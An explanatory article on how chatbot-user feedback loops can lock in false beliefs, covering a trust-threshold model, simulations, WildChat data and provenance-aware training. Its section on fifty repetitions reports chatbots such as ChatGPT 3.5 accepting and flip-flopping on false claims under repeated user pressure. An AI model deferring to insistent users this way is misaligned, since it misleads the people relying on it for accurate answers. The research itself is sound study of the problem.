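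An agent's confidence rises by one unit with each measurement it makes. It also adds the confidence of anyone it listens to, multiplied by a level of trust. Let *a* be the chatbot's trust in each person and *b* each person's trust in the chatbot. A trust of 1 means that the other's belief counts in full, and 0 means that it counts for nothing. In each round:

- a person's new confidence = own measurements + *b* × the chatbot's confidence
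- the chatbot's new confidence = own measurements + (*N* − 1) × *a* × one person's confidence

Substituting the second line into the first shows what happens to confidence that travels to the chatbot and back, which takes two rounds:

- a person's confidence two rounds later = measurements + (*N* − 1) × *a* × *b* × the person's confidence now

The measurements add confidence at a steady rate. If (*N* − 1)*ab* is below one, the returning confidence shrinks on every trip, so the measurements determine what people believe, and the average of many measurements approaches the truth. If the product is above one, the returning confidence grows exponentially, so new measurements soon make no difference and everyone keeps believing whatever answer the early rounds happened to favor.

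With 100 people, a small change in trust is enough to cross the threshold. The figures in the table follow from the equations.

| | Trust of 0.09 each way | Trust of 0.11 each way |
|---|---|---|
| (*N* − 1)*ab* | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| What remains of 100 units of confidence after ten return trips | 12 | 673 |
| Direct weight of a person's own measurements after 50 rounds | 21% | 0.7% |
| The same weight in the long run | 17% | 0% |

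*The Lock-in Hypothesis* includes a proof and 15 numerical runs at each of three values of the product. At 0.9, the group's belief approached the truth. At 1.0, it still moved towards the truth, but the group became overconfident. At 1.1, every run settled on a false value. The theorem as printed refers to each agent's private average, which would approach the truth at any level of trust, but the proof concerns the belief that includes other agents' opinions, which is evidently what the researchers meant.

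### How wrong the group would be

"False" in this theorem means "not exactly right". When trust is 0.11, the first ten rounds permanently keep 61% of the weight, but with 100 people those rounds contain a thousand measurements, whose errors largely cancel. By the same equations, the group's final error would typically be about 3% of the error in a single measurement. Stronger trust makes the error larger because the result depends on fewer early measurements.

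The greater danger is that the group can no longer learn. Its confidence keeps growing as though new evidence were arriving, so a better measurement in round 200 has no effect.

The model also understates the problem for popular falsehoods, because it assumes that people's errors are independent. A thousand people who inherited the knuckle myth from their parents provide no more evidence than one such person, and averaging their beliefs gives the myth. If everyone's evidence has the same bias, even a group below the threshold settles on the wrong answer. Low trust still helps, because a group below the threshold can respond when doctors publish better evidence, while a group above it can't.

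### Trust in larger groups

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* calls the condition for lock-in "relatively weak", because with 100 people a trust of just over 0.1 each way is enough. By this reasoning, a chatbot with a hundred million users would need a trust of only 0.0001 each way. But the paper acknowledges in a footnote that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. Its example is a poll of five million people, which may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends.

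This concession could remove the effect of group size. Suppose the chatbot divides a fixed amount of trust equally among its users. Doubling the number of users then halves *a*, and the product stays the same. If the users' combined opinion counts as much as the chatbot's own evidence, (*N* − 1)*a* equals 1, and lock-in requires *b* to be above 1, meaning that each person trusts the chatbot more than themselves. This is a much stronger condition, though some people do meet it, particularly on subjects they know nothing about.

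It isn't clear which assumption is closer to how developers train language models. Each user's words are a smaller share of a larger corpus, which suggests that *a* falls. But a model also becomes more confident in a claim as more texts repeat it, which suggests that the total trust grows. Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for a real chatbot, so we can't yet tell whether today's systems are above or below the threshold.

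The researchers extend the result to people with different levels of trust. To find out whether a group locks in, they multiply each person's trust in the chatbot by the chatbot's trust in that person, then add up the results. The group locks in if the total stays above one. Suppose ten people have a trust of 0.4 each way and the other ninety have 0.01. The total is 1.6, so the group locks in, even though the average trust is only about 0.05. If everyone had that average trust, the total would be 0.24 and the group would not lock in. A few devoted users could therefore keep an error going for everybody, provided that their words also carry extra weight in training.

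The model also applies to one person and one chatbot. If each trusts the other slightly more than itself, the product is above one. Adapting a chatbot to each user would therefore create many small echo chambers in place of one large one.

### Evidence from outside

Adding people's sources of truth besides the chatbot to the equations doesn't by itself prevent lock-in. The model already includes an endless supply of measurements from outside the loop, and lock-in still occurs above the threshold.

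The measurements lose influence partly because the equations don't make trust depend on accuracy. A person whose measurements contradict the chatbot for 200 rounds still trusts it just as much. Real people often stop relying on a source they caught in an obvious error. If enough of them did so, the product would fall below one and the measurements would gradually regain their influence. This is more likely for a claim that people can check, such as a shop's opening hours, than for one about the long-term effects of a habit.

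The researchers mention that human fact-checking and abilities that language models acquire without learning from people also work against lock-in, but they leave open how strong these forces are compared with the loop. For example, a model that can look up medical studies and judge their quality has better evidence than its users' opinions. In the equations, such a model would be a chatbot with much more accurate measurements, or one that gives its users' beliefs less weight.

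### A hundred simulated people

To test whether the same thing happens in ordinary language, the researchers simulated 100 agents using GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents held opinions on four topics from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court after her second cancer diagnosis.

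In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", also played by GPT-4.1-nano. They treated it as an expert, but its views were based on theirs. Another model rated every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics the opinions became much more alike, ending near 0.1 or 0.9, and the result held over eight runs. In the Ginsburg discussion, the agents began in two opposing camps, with an average rating of about 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly all of their opinions were close to 0.9.

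The equations only average what people already think, so they would predict a result near the middle rather than this movement to an extreme. The agents' instructions may explain the difference. The researchers told the agents to state their updated belief in fewer than ten words, to take an unambiguous stance and not to say that the issue was complex, which ruled out an answer like "both sides have a point". They also told the agents that the authority had expertise and how much to trust it.

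The agents also received no new evidence, and none of the four topics has a simple factual answer. The simulation therefore shows that language models under these instructions will converge, but not that they converge on something false. A better test would use questions with known answers and let some agents find reliable evidence halfway through. The researchers want to add new evidence in future simulations.

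### Real conversations with ChatGPT

The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations on a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models. It contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. The researchers used a language model to extract millions of concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were on average, on a scale from 0 if all the concepts are identical to 1 if they are all unrelated. The main analysis covered only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

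The first prediction was that users' messages would become less diverse over time. Messages about moral, political and religious concepts became less diverse among people using GPT-4 but more diverse among people using GPT-3.5. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both groups. The researchers suggest that people may have moved different kinds of work to the two models, but say this wouldn't explain such a large difference on value-laden subjects.

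The second prediction was that diversity would start to fall faster whenever the website replaced a model with a newer version, because the newer one had learned from more recent human text or ratings. In the main analysis, this happened at all three replacements the researchers could study. The result for the last GPT-3.5 version was not robust, and one alternative measure showed a shift towards greater diversity that was not statistically significant.

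The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users individually, to check that the change didn't come from different people using the site. Diversity fell after new versions by all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the main one was not (*p* = 0.07). Among less active users, diversity tended to rise with use. New users often discover more things to do with a chatbot, and those who find it dull stop coming back.

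A change in trend on the day of a replacement is better evidence than a general decline, because most other influences change gradually. The website also usually switched versions later than OpenAI released them, which makes publicity a less likely cause. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways. It may write longer answers, refuse more political questions or handle some tasks better, and any of these could change what people ask about. OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training data for outsiders to check whether a new version learned from text that earlier versions influenced. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity drops.

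Even a proven loss of diversity would not be evidence of false belief. If everyone who believed the knuckle myth learned the truth, opinions about knuckles would become less diverse. WildChat also records the subjects people raise, not what they think about them. Two users who both ask about immigration count as similar even if they disagree about it. AI companies could run a much better test by randomly keeping some users on an older version of the model for longer and asking both groups factual questions.

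### Whether language models count repetition as evidence

The equations assume that the chatbot treats each person's belief as independent evidence. Training does something close to this, because each paraphrase of a claim counts as another text. How a model responds to repetition in the text it reads while answering is a separate question that matters for chatbots that search the web.

An early test suggested that models respond to repetition much as people do. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* compared 1,000 British volunteers with 1,000 participants simulated by a version of GPT-3. Both groups rated 32 statements, then rated a second set of 32, half of which were repeated from the first. For a statement of average plausibility, repetition raised truth ratings on a six-point scale by 0.26 points among the volunteers and 0.54 points in GPT-3. These estimates are too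 imprecise to show that GPT-3 was more susceptible than the volunteers.

In both groups, the effect disappeared when the first task was also to judge truth. But GPT-3 was poor at judging truth even without repetition, giving "Spiders have exactly six legs" the highest possible truth rating, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

In the social-media simulations by Bouleimen and colleagues, the effect of repetition depended on the model. Repeating a statement across the feeds raised its truth rating by 0.98 points on a seven-point scale for Gemma and 1.01 for Qwen, but only 0.10 for Llama. It made no measurable difference for GPT-5-nano. Raising the temperature did not change this pattern.

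These differences are large enough to matter for the loop. Nothing in the feeds indicated that anyone had checked the statement between appearances, so the correct response was to leave the rating unchanged. GPT-5-nano did this, which shows that a model can avoid counting copies. But all four models are small, and the researchers chose them partly for their speed. The surrounding posts also explained about as much of the variation in ratings as the statements did, so a model that ignores repetition in one setting might not ignore it in another.

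### Fifty repetitions from one user

A user who keeps repeating a claim provides no new evidence either. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment by Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and sent each one 50 times in a row to each of seven models, keeping the whole conversation in context. This produced 5,000 responses per model.

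Most of the models rarely accepted the falsehoods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in four responses (0.08%), Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1%, and four others in less than 1.5%. ChatGPT 3.5 was the exception, accepting them in 12.3% of responses. It accepted three of the 100 statements at first and 18 by the fiftieth repetition. It agreed with some statements in one response and disagreed in the next. Asking each question only once would have missed most of this behavior.

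The researchers judged how obscure a statement was by how few results Google returned for it. Obscure statements made up 18% of the total but 23.4% of those accepted, so the models were about 1.4 times as likely to accept them as other statements. In the university's announcement, *Study*, Kelley reports that all seven models were more vulnerable on obscure topics. This fits the evidence on data voids, though the difference is modest, perhaps because most of the statements reversed widely known facts.

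In a second experiment, the researchers argued with the models, using 33 prompts that escalated from mild disagreement to insults. According to ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 accepted the falsehood in 22.2% of its responses. But many of its replies were sarcastic, and the people who classified them often disagreed about what they meant, so the true figure could be considerably lower.

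The researchers also showed the models their own false answers in a new conversation. Four models corrected all of theirs, which suggests that they had the right information and made the errors because of pressure in the earlier conversation. Claude corrected none of its four false answers, but that sample is too small to conclude much from.

Marvin Slepian, the study's senior researcher, told Kelley that the work had taken three years and that the models still had "the same unfixed characteristics". The results don't support the second claim well, because the newer models did far better than ChatGPT 3.5. Developers have also since replaced all seven models.

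The experiment also can't distinguish between two reasons a model might give in. The model may treat the fiftieth repetition as additional evidence, or it may only be deferring to an insistent user. Deference is still a problem, but the remedy is to train the model to disagree politely. If the model is counting repetitions as evidence, it needs to learn to recognise when two reports have the same origin.

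### Training a model to ignore copies

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained models to do this. They wrote artificial yes-or-no problems, each with reports from named sources that had visible records of past successes and failures. The prompt made clear whether each report was a new observation or a relay of an earlier report. A short calculation could therefore find the correct probability for each problem.

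Suppose a source has been right eight times and wrong twice. The researchers' formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a reliability of 9/12, or 75%. If the odds start even, one report of "yes" from this source should raise the probability of "yes" to 75%. Eight relays of that report should leave the probability at 75%.

They trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, in two ways. The ordinary method taught them the correct probabilities for individual problems. The new method also compared related versions of each problem and penalised the model in three situations:

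- its answer changed when the only addition was a relay or an irrelevant report
- new evidence changed its answer by the wrong amount, for example because several relays had come first
- its answer depended on the order of the reports

The table shows the average errors in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. An error of 1 would turn a probability of 50% into 73% or 27%, and an error of 0.1 into about 52% or 48%.

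| Model | Measure | Ordinary training | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Change after eight relays | 1.01 | 0.09 |
| Phi-4-mini | Change after eight relays | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-4B | Error in responding to new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Phi-4-mini | Error in responding to new evidence | 0.75 | 0.41 |

The new method cut the effect of relays by about 90% and the error in responding to new evidence by more than 40%. The models' probabilities for individual problems became very slightly less accurate, but the loss was smaller than the limit the researchers had set in advance.

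A model could pass the relay test by ignoring every new report. To rule this out, Huang and colleagues compared pairs of reports with the same author and content, where one was a relay and the other a new observation. After ordinary training, Qwen scored 0.03 and Phi 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no distinction between the two) to 1 (perfect distinction). With the new method, they scored 0.78 and 0.77.

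The researchers then simulated a small feedback loop. In each of three rounds, the model gave its view and one to three imaginary people repeated it back, with more repetitions when the model was more confident. When a new observation arrived, the models trained with the new method had drifted less and responded to it more accurately. Their errors were 65% to 77% lower for Qwen and 79% to 91% lower for Phi, depending on the measure.

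In terms of the threshold, such training stops the chatbot's confidence from building on itself when it comes back through people's opinions. If the chatbot detected its own earlier answer in a person's opinion and gave that part no weight, the double counting would end, however much weight each otherwise gave the other's opinion.

The artificial setting leaves out the hardest step, which is finding a report's origin. These prompts identified every relay, and the researchers treat that step as a separate problem. A newspaper article that calls the coati a "Brazilian aardvark" doesn't mention that the name came from Wikipedia, and a health newsletter seldom mentions that its advice on knuckles came from a chatbot. The simulation also replaced people with a formula that set how many relays to add. The method has not yet been tested on real web pages, where a model would have to use dates, shared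 wording and missing sources to work out which reports are copies.
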